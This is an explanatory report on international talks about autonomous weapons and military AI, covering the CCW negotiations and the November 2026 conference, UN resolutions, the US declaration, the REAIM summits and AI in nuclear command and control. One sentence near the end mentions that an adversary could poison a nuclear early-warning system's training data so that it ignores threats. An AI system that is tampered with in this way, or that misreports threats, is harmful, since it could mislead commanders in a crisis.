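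A second resolution passed on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed and 15 states abstaining. It led to a two-day meeting in New York in May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). States outside the CCW could take part as equals, and the discussion extended to policing, which the law of armed conflict does not cover. Many governments called for a treaty, and most of these wanted a strict ban on unpredictable weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC repeated their call for a binding agreement by 2026. But the meeting had no power to negotiate.

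The Assembly adopted a third resolution in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had not opposed either earlier resolution, voted against this one. In October 2026 the First Committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China abstained, which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, described as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

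Support also grew within the Geneva talks. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the chair's rolling text was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later, 76 did. Human Rights Watch noted that 70 of the 76 were parties to the CCW and so had a say in its decisions. Those 70 made up more than half of the CCW's 128 parties.

These numbers measure different things. A government that votes for negotiations on "an instrument" may have a political declaration in mind, so the 163 votes in New York should not be counted as votes for a treaty. A News reported that Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty at the November conference. The 70 parties had made the most specific commitment, because they accepted a particular text as a starting point and belonged to the body that would negotiate it.

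### Five days and a night

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on binding rules. They wanted to agree on a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, which summarised reporting by The Guardian. The United States had suggested in early October that negotiations should take five years, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can negotiate a treaty in fifteen months, about as long as they needed for the one on cluster munitions.

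According to a United Nations transcript, the parties had reserved the presidency for the Non-Aligned Movement in 2025, but a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, became president. News agencies mostly dropped the umlaut from his name. The spelling here follows *Universalisation* (2025), by the Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations.

On Monday 16 November, before any discussion of weapons, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. The parties could not adopt an agenda until they resolved this, and the session stopped before noon. Six hours later Thöni was still looking for a solution. Russia's representative promised him "full, positive and constructive support".

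Russia accused the EU of politicising the talks, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. Campaigners suspected that Moscow wanted to avoid public criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The objection moved most of the week's work into closed informal meetings. It also affected governments outside the treaty, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the president over their exclusion, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, another summary of The Guardian's report.

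HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that on Thursday the Russian delegation repeatedly demanded changes to the draft final report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. France meanwhile sought support for an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

By then most delegations seem to have been fairly close to agreement. *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an AFP report carried by HeadTopics, quotes an unnamed diplomat who thought the parties were very near to agreeing "on the need to negotiate something", with only one delegation actively opposed. AFP also saw a draft decision under which the parties would have negotiated a "framework protocol". The protocol would mainly have written down how existing IHL applies to autonomous weapons and explored ways to implement it, and the parties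 could have developed further rules where appropriate. It would have been binding, even if most of its contents were already law.

The talks ran past Friday's deadline. Technicians needed the main hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship, so the delegates moved to a smaller room upstairs. Shortly before midnight they spent much of a break huddled around the Russian representative, and later about fifteen of them conferred on a staircase. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, told journalists that some countries had the power and others the majority, and that leaving with nothing would be terrible. The conference ended a little before 5 a.m. on Saturday.

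### What the parties agreed

The parties gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. The instrument is to address how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, how states implement it, and other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open".

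The word "elaborate" was a compromise. Thöni said that some delegations would not accept "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reported, citing a Swiss broadcast. A mandate to elaborate can still produce a treaty, as it did with the UN cybercrime convention of 2024, but that mandate specified a convention from the start. The parties to the CCW left the legal form open. They had also done so in 2002, before the protocol on explosive remnants, but that time they agreed to negotiate.

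The new mandate is a modest step forward from the 2023 one because the group now has to write an instrument rather than list what one might contain. Thöni expected the work to clarify which weapons IHL prohibits and which ones states may keep but should regulate. This would preserve the two-tier approach. The emphasis on applying existing law also resembles an idea that Portugal put forward in 2021. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Portugal suggested compiling a compendium of how IHL covers autonomy in weapons, and other delegations answered that this was too little for such an urgent problem.

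One state can still stop the process at any stage, including the recommendation on legal form. That recommendation will presumably go to the parties' annual meeting in 2028, since the next review conference is not due until about 2031.

Optimistic readings of such mandates have been wrong before. In December 2021 Thomas Goebel, then Germany's disarmament ambassador, read that year's vague mandate as an instruction to agree on concrete measures in 2022 (News, *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots*, 2021), but the group's 2022 report contained none.

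The procedural dispute also kept the conference from its routine work of examining how states have carried out the convention and its existing protocols. Any government that wanted to discuss the mines laid across Ukraine, for example, lost its regular occasion to do so. Nakamitsu called the failure "very unfortunate" at a time of growing conflict, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

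### How much of the outcome was Russia's doing

Most accounts of the week blame Russia. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately obstructed the talks and did not act in good faith, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. These diplomats mostly spoke anonymously about closed meetings, and Russia's own explanation has received less attention. Russia still said that existing law is enough.

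Other states also had reasons to be content with the result. The United States opposed binding rules and had voted against negotiations in New York a month earlier. Its diplomats said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, but they did not commit to a treaty. The Guardian also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as preferring a non-binding agreement. Germany's position had weakened since 2021, when a new government promised in its coalition agreement to work for a binding international ban.

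According to the same account, European and NATO states, as well as China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one. The two statements are compatible if some governments preferred a non-binding text but would not have blocked a protocol. That would also explain why the diplomat who spoke to AFP counted only one active opponent. Meyer was less charitable, saying that "nobody's innocent" and suggesting that other countries stood behind Russia. Under a consensus rule, these governments never had to show what they would have done if Russia had dropped its opposition.

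### The Geneva talks after twelve years

The talks have given the parties an agreed description of the weapons, an account of what people must do when using them, and measures to reduce the risks. A defence ministry can copy this common vocabulary into its own rules, and governments that decided to write a treaty outside Geneva could start from it.

The main military powers have also stayed in the talks. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States all belong to the CCW, and none of them blocked the elements of September 2026. The convention grew from 125 parties in late 2021 to 128 while the talks were under way. The value of the major powers' participation is harder to judge. It gave the agreed description more authority than a text from like-minded states could have, but it did not require any of these governments to change a weapon or a plan.

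The talks have not produced any binding rules. The parties to the CCW last adopted a protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war, so The Guardian's report that the convention has adopted no new law on weapons for thirty years is slightly unfair. Their talks on cluster munitions failed, and they spent five years on a protocol for mines other than anti-personnel mines, such as those that destroy vehicles. According to the United Nations record of the 2006 review conference, Austria's delegate regretted that the work on mines had ended without agreement, but still supported a detailed set of rules that the experts had published the year before. The elements on autonomous weapons could also become a finished draft that some governments praise but none has to follow.

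The talks also produced no means of verification. Verification is difficult partly because, under the agreed description, the same munition may or may not count as autonomous, depending on whether people picked the target or only the search area. An inspector who counted munitions in a warehouse would learn very little about whether they would count as autonomous. To find out how an army had used one, investigators would need the mission data, which that army holds. The group removed a reference to traceability from its text in September, so the elements do not establish that a system should leave such a record.

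The Geneva talks' effect on the battlefield is the hardest to judge. Nobody has shown that an army gave up or delayed an autonomous weapon because of them. Activists say drones have chosen and struck targets on their own in a few instances, but there has been no widespread rollout, according to an Associated Press report that WFTV carried. Armies could be holding back for other reasons, such as distrust of the software or cheaper alternatives. Outsiders usually cannot tell from a video of a strike whether an operator approved it, so they cannot measure restraint reliably. The talks may have influenced lawyers and engineers inside defence ministries, but so far there is no public evidence of this.

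### The case against consensus

Before the 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch and its partner organisations complained that some states had been "weaponizing" the consensus rule against progress.

The week in November is the best evidence for this argument. A majority of the parties had already accepted the experts' text as a basis for negotiations, and delegates had a draft decision that would have opened them, but they ended the week with a weaker one. The consensus rule also covers the agenda and the role of observers, so Russia did not have to oppose the draft openly on Monday. Spending two days on who may attend is as useful to an opponent as spending them on a bad proposal, and it attracts less attention.

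Delay also helps states that benefit from having no rules. They only have to keep the talks going, while their armies gain experience with the weapons and become less willing to give them up. Magnus Lovold of Lex International, a fund that supports campaigns for new treaties, described the present as an "Oppenheimer moment", after which rules would be much harder to establish.

Defenders of consensus can answer that the rule did not create the disagreement. If the parties had voted at midnight on 20 November, the seven-state proposal might well have passed, and the expert group would then have drafted a protocol in 2027. But a protocol binds only the states that join it, and Russia and the United States would have voted against the mandate and later declined to ratify the result. The consensus rule explains why no negotiations are under way, but the governments with the most advanced weapons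 have other reasons for not wanting a treaty, and a vote would not have persuaded them.

The consensus rule might also have improved the text. Because Israel, Russia and the United States had to accept every paragraph in September, they worked through examples of air defence and guided missiles that a meeting of like-minded states might have ignored. But to reach consensus, the group also deleted provisions in the last week. Whether that compromise was worthwhile depends on whether the states that asked for the deletions will now apply what is left.

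### Whether a treaty without the main powers would matter

Supporters of a treaty have three ways around the consensus rule. They could use the majority procedure in Article 8 of the convention. Seventy parties are more than enough to invoke it, but doing so would only force opponents to block a finished text in public. They could ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote. Or they could meet on their own, as the sponsors of the treaties on mines and cluster munitions did.

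The usual objection is that a treaty would be of little use if dozens of countries banned weapons that none of them produced. Diplomats in Geneva were already giving this warning in 2021, and the problem has become more serious since. Britain, France and Germany, which all joined the treaty on cluster munitions, reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons in 2026, as did Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. If these governments stayed out along with China, Israel, Russia and the United States, a treaty on autonomous weapons would cover very few of the armies building them.

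Two earlier treaties show that going through the General Assembly can have very different results. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that needed consensus. A week later its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it with 154 votes in favour. Most of the exporters had wanted an agreement and had helped to write the text. Britain, France and Germany joined, and China followed in 2020, although Russia never signed and the United States did not ratify. The Assembly also opened the negotiations that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks and none has joined the treaty. On present evidence, autonomous weapons fall somewhere between these two cases.

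Positions can shift once negotiations begin. Britain went to the Dublin conference on cluster munitions in May 2008 hoping to keep some of its own, but gave them up before the conference ended. Officials who prefer a non-binding text in Geneva, where a treaty seems impossible, might decide differently if a treaty were about to open for signature and their parliaments were asking about it. This is a reasonable hope, but the war in Ukraine has made European governments more cautious about giving up weapons than they were in 2008.

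Campaigners also argue that a treaty can influence states that never join it, as the mine treaty may have influenced the United States. Any such influence comes partly from how easy mines are to recognise. A photograph of one in a field is evidence that somebody laid it, and it embarrasses the army responsible. An army accused of breaking a norm on autonomous weapons could say that an operator approved the strike, and a photograph of the wrecked drone would not show whether a person chose its target. A treaty on these weapons would therefore probably put less pressure on outsiders than the mine treaty did. A treaty that included the main powers would face the same difficulty, because their rivals could not check their compliance either.

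A better argument for a treaty among willing states is that it could limit the spread of autonomous weapons, whether or not it shames Russia or the United States. Countries that do not make these weapons may later buy them, since most defence ministries can afford small armed drones. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that weapons targeting people could also reach armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them. A treaty could commit a hundred governments not to buy such weapons, host their production or let them pass through their ports. It would shrink the market and might keep some weapons out of civil wars, even if it had no effect on a conflict between major powers.

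The sceptics are probably right that a treaty without the main producers would change little on the front line in Ukraine in the near future. Their argument that everyone should therefore wait for consensus is weaker, because twelve years of talks under the consensus rule have not restrained those producers either. A state can stay in the Geneva talks without having to give anything up, so its participation there achieves less than joining a binding treaty would.

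The two routes can also run at the same time. The new mandate does not stop the General Assembly from starting its own process, and Stop Killer Robots had named the Assembly as a possible forum before the conference opened. The prospect of an Assembly process may even help the Geneva talks, because a government that wants to keep the subject in a forum where it has a veto has a reason to let that forum produce something. In November 2023, about two weeks after the First Committee's first vote on autonomous weapons, the parties agreed to formulate elements. In November 2026, a month after 163 states had called for negotiations, they agreed to elaborate an instrument. The timing could be a coincidence, since the group's mandate was due for renewal both times.

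A parallel process would require smaller delegations to staff two sets of meetings, and Russia, which complained in 2023 that the Assembly was undermining the expert group, could use it as a reason to stop cooperating in the group. Supporters of a treaty also have to decide how long to wait. If they wait for the group's recommendation in 2028 and one state then blocks it, they will have lost two years in which more armies will have bought these weapons. They will also have to decide without Guterres, who pressed for a treaty by 2026 and leaves office at the end of that year.

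## Working groups on military AI outside the Geneva talks, 2023 to 2026

Anything the Geneva group writes by 2028 will cover only autonomous weapons, but most military AI has other uses. For example, software might search drone video, intercepted calls and old reports overnight and give an air force a ranked list of forty buildings to bomb. An officer then approves each strike and a pilot carries it out. Nobody has used an autonomous weapon, so the elements of September 2026 do not apply, even if the officer had thirty seconds for each building and could not see why the software chose it.

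US forces used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Some armed forces also have decision-support systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. Other software translates documents, predicts when an engine will fail or plans supply convoys. Mistakes in this software mostly waste time and money, although people can die if a convoy takes the wrong road.

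Since 2023, governments have tried three ways of setting standards for military uses of AI. The United States wrote a declaration and invited other governments to join it. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits and later took the subject to the UN General Assembly.

### The American declaration and its working groups

The US State Department published its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, at first in its own name. After consulting other governments it issued a revised version that November, without an earlier clause on nuclear weapons. The declaration is not legally binding. It contains ten measures, under which endorsing states should:

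- make sure that their armed forces adopt and apply these principles;
- take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful, and consider how AI could help protect civilians;
- have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences, including weapons;
- reduce unintended bias;
- make sure that personnel take appropriate care when they develop and use AI;
- build systems with methods, data and documentation that their own defence staff can audit;
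- train users to understand a system's limits and to avoid trusting it too readily;
- give each system explicit, well-defined uses;
- test systems rigorously throughout their lives, and monitor those that keep learning;
- build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch a system off.

Two of these measures would matter for the software that ranks buildings. The first additional protocol requires its parties to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but lawyers can argue about whether a program that only makes lists is any of these. The declaration's measure on legal reviews avoids this argument because it applies to all military AI. The measure on well-defined uses would stop an air force that had tested software on tank depots from using it on blocks of flats. But the declaration sets no acceptable error rate or minimum time for a human check, and it often relies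 on the word "appropriate".

By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Israel, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and most NATO members. Brazil, China, India and Russia had not.

In March 2024 delegates from about sixty countries met at the University of Maryland and chose five governments to lead a year of work in three groups. Bahrain and the United States led the group on assurance, which covers testing and safe design. Canada and Portugal led the one on accountability, and Austria led the one on oversight. The groups were supposed to prepare for a second general meeting in 2025. Their task was easier than that of the Geneva experts because every participating country had either accepted the ten measures or was interested in them. They could compare how each defence ministry tests its software without first settling whether rules were desirable, but they could not learn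 anything about Chinese or Russian practice.

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The declaration has no secretariat, and its endorsers decide how much to publish about how they carry it out, so outsiders have little evidence of what the three groups produced or whether they still meet. In November 2025 an American delegate told the First Committee that the United States had been the first country to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for military AI, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate did not mention the declaration. A government still promoting it would have had good reason to mention it, though a four-minute statement on several resolutions leaves out a great deal.

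### Three summits

The Netherlands, with South Korea as its partner, hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. Companies, academics and campaigners attended alongside ministers. The hosts did not invite Russia. Governments endorsed a short "Call to Action" that encouraged them to write national strategies and principles. Israel attended but did not endorse it.

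The "Blueprint for Action" from the Seoul summit of September 2024 was more specific. It states that people remain responsible for what military AI does, and that those who use it should be able to understand and trace its outputs. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the blueprint or explain in detail why. Some observers pointed to a clause on human control over nuclear weapons as a possible reason.

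The third summit was due in September 2025, a year after the second, but the organisers postponed it to February 2026 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, SIPRI, 2026). Delegations from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, and discussed twenty principles, including clear chains of command, risk assessments, and robust testing and training. Under the principles, states would also share information about their national oversight where security allowed.

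| Summit | Text | States that backed it at the time | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 | No | No |

Canada, France, Germany, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom were among the 35. The text was non-binding, like its predecessors, but Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates instead blamed tense relations between the United States and its European allies, which they said made some countries hesitate to sign any joint text. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves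 while their adversaries move ahead.

These explanations are hard to separate because the text became more detailed while the politics worsened. Still, the American refusal came only three months after the United States had told the First Committee that it welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN. The summit was outside the UN, and many of the Spanish principles resembled measures in the United States' own declaration.

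### The independent commission

At The Hague, the Dutch government also announced an independent Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Former South Korean foreign minister Yun Byung-se chaired it, and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a research institute, coordinated its work. The commissioners, who did not represent governments, published a strategic guidance report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025.

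The title sums up the main idea, that armed forces have to build responsibility into a system from the start because they can do little about it once the system is in use. For the building list, engineers decide early on whether the officer's screen will show the evidence and the software's confidence level for each entry. A lawyer who first sees the finished product can object to the screen, but by then the program may not have kept the evidence.

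The commission could say what it liked because nobody had to agree to it, but for the same reason no government had to respond. HCSS's *Summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM)* describes commissioners and experts working throughout the A Coruña summit on practical ways to apply principles. The summit's principles on risk assessment and testing are close to what such a commission would recommend, but governments had been discussing both for years. The commission may have influenced the text's drafters more than it influenced the fifty delegations that did not endorse the text.

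### The General Assembly takes up military AI

In autumn 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea proposed the first General Assembly resolution on military AI in general. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia opposed and six states abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 on 24 December. HCSS gives the vote as 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted in favour.

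The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) covers the whole life of a system, from before it is designed until it is retired. It affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies throughout. The possible benefits it mentions include better protection of civilians, and the risks include an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. It also encourages states to share knowledge and good practice with developing countries, but none of these provisions gave an expert group anything to draft.

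The resolution's main practical request was for the Secretary-General to write a report. He was to collect the views of governments, companies, scientists and campaigners, summarise those of governments and catalogue the proposed rules, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". That phrase kept the new work separate from the Geneva group's. The report came out in June 2025, and Bruun and colleagues point out that it was the first by a Secretary-General on military AI. Russia had voted against the request but submitted a detailed statement of its position.

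The second resolution went slightly further by arranging three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to all states and to international organisations, the ICRC, academics, campaigners and industry. According to UNODA, officials would then write a factual summary for the First Committee. The UN secretariat estimated the extra cost at $77,600, including travel for two staff members. The Dutch delegate told the committee that the sponsors did not presume a fixed endpoint and wanted states to define one together as their understanding grew.

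The committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China neither voted against the resolution nor abstained.

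### The quarrel over the word "responsible"

Many delegations disliked the phrase "responsible application", which the sponsors had taken from the summits. The 2024 resolution explains it as AI that is "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" and that armed forces use lawfully. In the committee debate of November 2025, according to an unofficial machine-generated transcript from UN Transcripts, Russia said the sponsors were promoting an exclusively Western approach based on criteria unknown to international humanitarian law. Iran called the phrase ambiguous and suspected it would be used to restrict other countries' access to technology. Iran also thought it was premature to claim that existing international law fully applied to AI.

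Mexico voted for the resolution but raised much the same objection. Its delegate said that member states had not agreed on what "responsible" meant, and that the sponsors seemed to have decided its meaning beforehand. The delegate also pointed out that countries already using military AI were writing standards for countries that were not, and complained that the sponsors resisted clear references to human control. Egypt also supported the text, but wanted stronger language on human control and objected to giving the opportunities and dangers equal weight.

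India voted for the resolution but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict. The committee kept the operative paragraph on international law by 144 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The large majority for the resolution therefore hid disagreement about the words that would matter most in a set of rules, since a government could vote for three days of discussion without accepting any of the standards.

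Russia also objected to the meeting itself. Its delegate argued that the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to all member states, could discuss the subject at no extra cost, and that the draft did not explain what status the final report would have or who would approve it. Belarus preferred to use the Disarmament Commission and the Geneva weapons group. Russia's question about the report was fair, though it invites suspicion because Russia used procedural questions to hold up the Geneva talks. The sponsors' answer was to have UN officials write a factual summary, which no state could block but which no state had agreed to.

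### Why the United States changed its vote

The American delegate explained that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate said the resolution risked being a first step towards a system of global governance with centralised control over a critical technology and American forces. The delegate called an attempt to settle the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty" that would stifle innovation, and also rejected the references to human rights law.

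Human rights law cannot by itself explain the change in the American vote, because the 2024 resolution affirmed its application in almost the same way and the United States voted for it. The new text added a three-day meeting, which had no power to negotiate. The American argument makes more sense as a worry about what might come later. Other UN processes on weapons have begun with a report, moved on to a meeting and ended in a demand for a treaty, and the Dutch delegate had declined to name an endpoint for this one. But the same worry applied in 2024, when the resolution encouraged states to hold exchanges within the UN.

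The larger change was in US policy. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) connects the vote with Trump's aim of global dominance in AI and with technology companies' claims that even mild international controls would hold back their models. The new position also extended well beyond AI. In *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, Bjertén and Varella (2025) report that in the same session the United States opposed a resolution against an arms race in outer space that the committee had passed without a vote since 2020, as well as texts on disarmament and development and on environmental norms. The United States might therefore not have voted for even a softer resolution on military AI.

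### Three days in Geneva and a third resolution

The informal exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to UNODA's agenda (2026), UN officials presented the Secretary-General's report on the first morning, then the Netherlands and South Korea spoke and delegations made general statements. The United States did not attend.

Klare reports that most of the discussion concerned conventional war. Government and academic experts explained how armed forces use AI to find targets and advise commanders. Many participants argued that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement and increase the risk of civilian casualties and unintended escalation. A targeting list that takes a night instead of a fortnight is useful partly because the enemy has had less time to move, and the staff who check it are under pressure to work just as fast.

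The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants did not agree on which proposal to pursue, though most thought more consultations would help. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states spend the following months considering what the General Assembly should do in the autumn.

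On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third resolution with 171 votes in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, and its sponsors kept the contested word "responsible". A structured dialogue sounds more regular than an informal exchange, but it still commits governments only to talking.

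Over the summer of 2026, UNIDIR set up a centre on AI, peace and security, and in October it announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reported that, according to UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, all five major nuclear powers had contributed money. The centre is also preparing voluntary guidelines for companies that design military AI and studying how armed groups might misuse it. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, but it has support from both China and the United States, which the summit in A Coruña did not get for its text.

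### What the UN's scientific panel leaves out

In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with forty experts, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only non-military applications, according to Telecom Live's *UN Resolution on AI Governance*. AI is contentious at the UN even when military uses are excluded. In November 2026 the Assembly's economic committee approved a text on the UN's role in AI, also limited to non-military uses, by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

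Resolution 79/239 excludes civilian AI, but the same commercial language model can have both civilian and military uses. If a defence ministry buys one to summarise intelligence reports, the panel can study how often the model invents facts when it summarises medical papers, but cannot assess what happens when it summarises intercepted phone calls for an officer choosing a target. Governments can discuss the military use in their military exchanges, but they have given no scientists the job of measuring it.

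The panel's findings may still help. If the panel concludes that a type of model becomes less reliable with unfamiliar data, a military lawyer can infer that it would be less reliable in war, where such data is common. These findings would not replace military trials. The seismologists who prepared for the test-ban treaty could exchange recordings and publish their networks' faults together. Armies would find it much harder to share the data on which a targeting system failed, because an adversary could use it to hide tanks. But they might be able to share test methods or invented scenarios without revealing much about their own systems.

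Excluding military uses probably made the panel more acceptable to governments that guard their defence secrets, though nobody knows whether they would have rejected a broader one. Diplomats who discuss military AI rely on briefings from invited experts, a Secretary-General's report made up largely of governments' views, and whatever UNIDIR's new centre produces.

### How the three efforts compare

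| | Political Declaration | REAIM summits | UN resolutions and exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 58 states by November 2024, without China, India or Russia | 85 countries at A Coruña, 35 of which backed the text | 167 votes in December 2025; the United States voted against and stayed away from Geneva |
| Detail | Ten measures for defence ministries | Rose from a short appeal to twenty principles | General statements, a catalogue of proposals and a summary of talks |
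| Technical work | Three working groups from 2024 | An independent commission | Expert briefings over three days |
| What a state has to do | Apply the measures and publish what it considers appropriate | Follow the principles voluntarily | Nothing specific |

The UN resolutions have by far the widest support but require the least, since a state can vote for one without changing how it tests any program. Small Wars Journal (2026) emphasises that individual states or organisations started the earlier discussions, whereas an overwhelming majority of countries voted for the exchanges in Geneva. That vote gives the Geneva exchanges more authority with governments that had no part in writing the American declaration, and they may be the only forum where countries that do not yet use military AI can make their concerns heard.

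HCSS argues that such forums can reinforce one another, with technical standards in one and political negotiation in another. The Dutch and South Korean governments seem to have had this in mind, since they ran the summits and sponsored the resolutions. But the connection drew objections from Russia and Mexico, which both said the resolution gave recognition to talks among small groups of countries. When an idea reaches the UN from a summit, governments that were absent or declined to sign notice that others have already agreed on it.

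The declaration's effects on national practice are the hardest to establish. The United States adopted five ethical principles for military AI in 2020 and revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, just before it published the declaration. Britain issued detailed internal rules on AI in defence in November 2024, but these implement a policy from June 2022. The governments with the most developed rules had largely written them before they endorsed anything, so their compliance is weak evidence of the declaration's influence.

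The declaration could make more difference to smaller armed forces that buy their software abroad and have no rules of their own. Clear evidence of this would be a ministry extending its legal review procedure from weapons to decision-support systems, or a purchase contract limiting a system to its tested uses. States do not have to publish either, and many would treat them as secret, so a few may have made such changes without disclosing them.

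The declaration has also done little to constrain the United States, which wrote it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by about half. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI, he listed testing and certification requirements among the possible obstacles to fielding new systems quickly. Neither step clearly breaks the declaration, because it calls for "appropriate and rigorous" testing and leaves each government to judge what that means.

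## Talks on AI in nuclear command and control, 2018 to 2026

Nobody can test software for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) on a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Targeting software is easier to test, since an air force can use its own tanks. Experts have studied AI in NC3 since about 2018, and several governments have since promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. The promises differ in how much of NC3 they cover.

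### Where AI could enter

Nuclear forces used computers long before AI was available to them. In an analysis for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani use "AI" for systems trained on large datasets, not those that follow pre-programmed rules. Governments keep most of their plans for AI in nuclear forces secret. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Indian research institute ORF, reproduces a comparison of American, Chinese and Russian sources by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. Sources from all three countries mention AI for early warning, support for commanders and targeting.

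In early warning, AI could help distinguish the heat of a missile launch from a fire or a reflection in satellite images. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Software trained on thousands of images of sunlit clouds might have avoided the mistake. But engineers would have to train it to recognise an attack using data from test launches and simulations, and RSIS warns that a system that does well in simulations may struggle in actual operations.

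Even a very accurate system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, the probability that an alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be one in a thousand, the same formula gives about 91%. The screen looks identical in both cases, so somebody has to judge the political situation as well as the signal. Better software would help. Halving the rate of false alarms would double the first figure, but an alarm on an ordinary day would still be wrong about 98 times out of 100, and officers who had seen fewer false alarms might be readier to believe it.

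The next function is assessment, in which officers work out how many missiles are coming, from where and towards what. They compare the satellite and radar data with intelligence reports. AI could combine far more sources in the few minutes available, but a single error could also distort its reading of all of them. According to RSIS, an adversary who tampered with the training data might cause a system to ignore specific threats, perhaps without anyone noticing until a crisis.

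Planners choose targets, weapons and routes long before a crisis and keep revising them. AI could shorten this work from months to days. Some of the Russian sources in Saltini's comparison describe it as useful for planning retaliation. A program that ranks options for a leader also influences which ones the leader considers. An option that nobody has entered, such as waiting for the next radar report, will not appear on the list.

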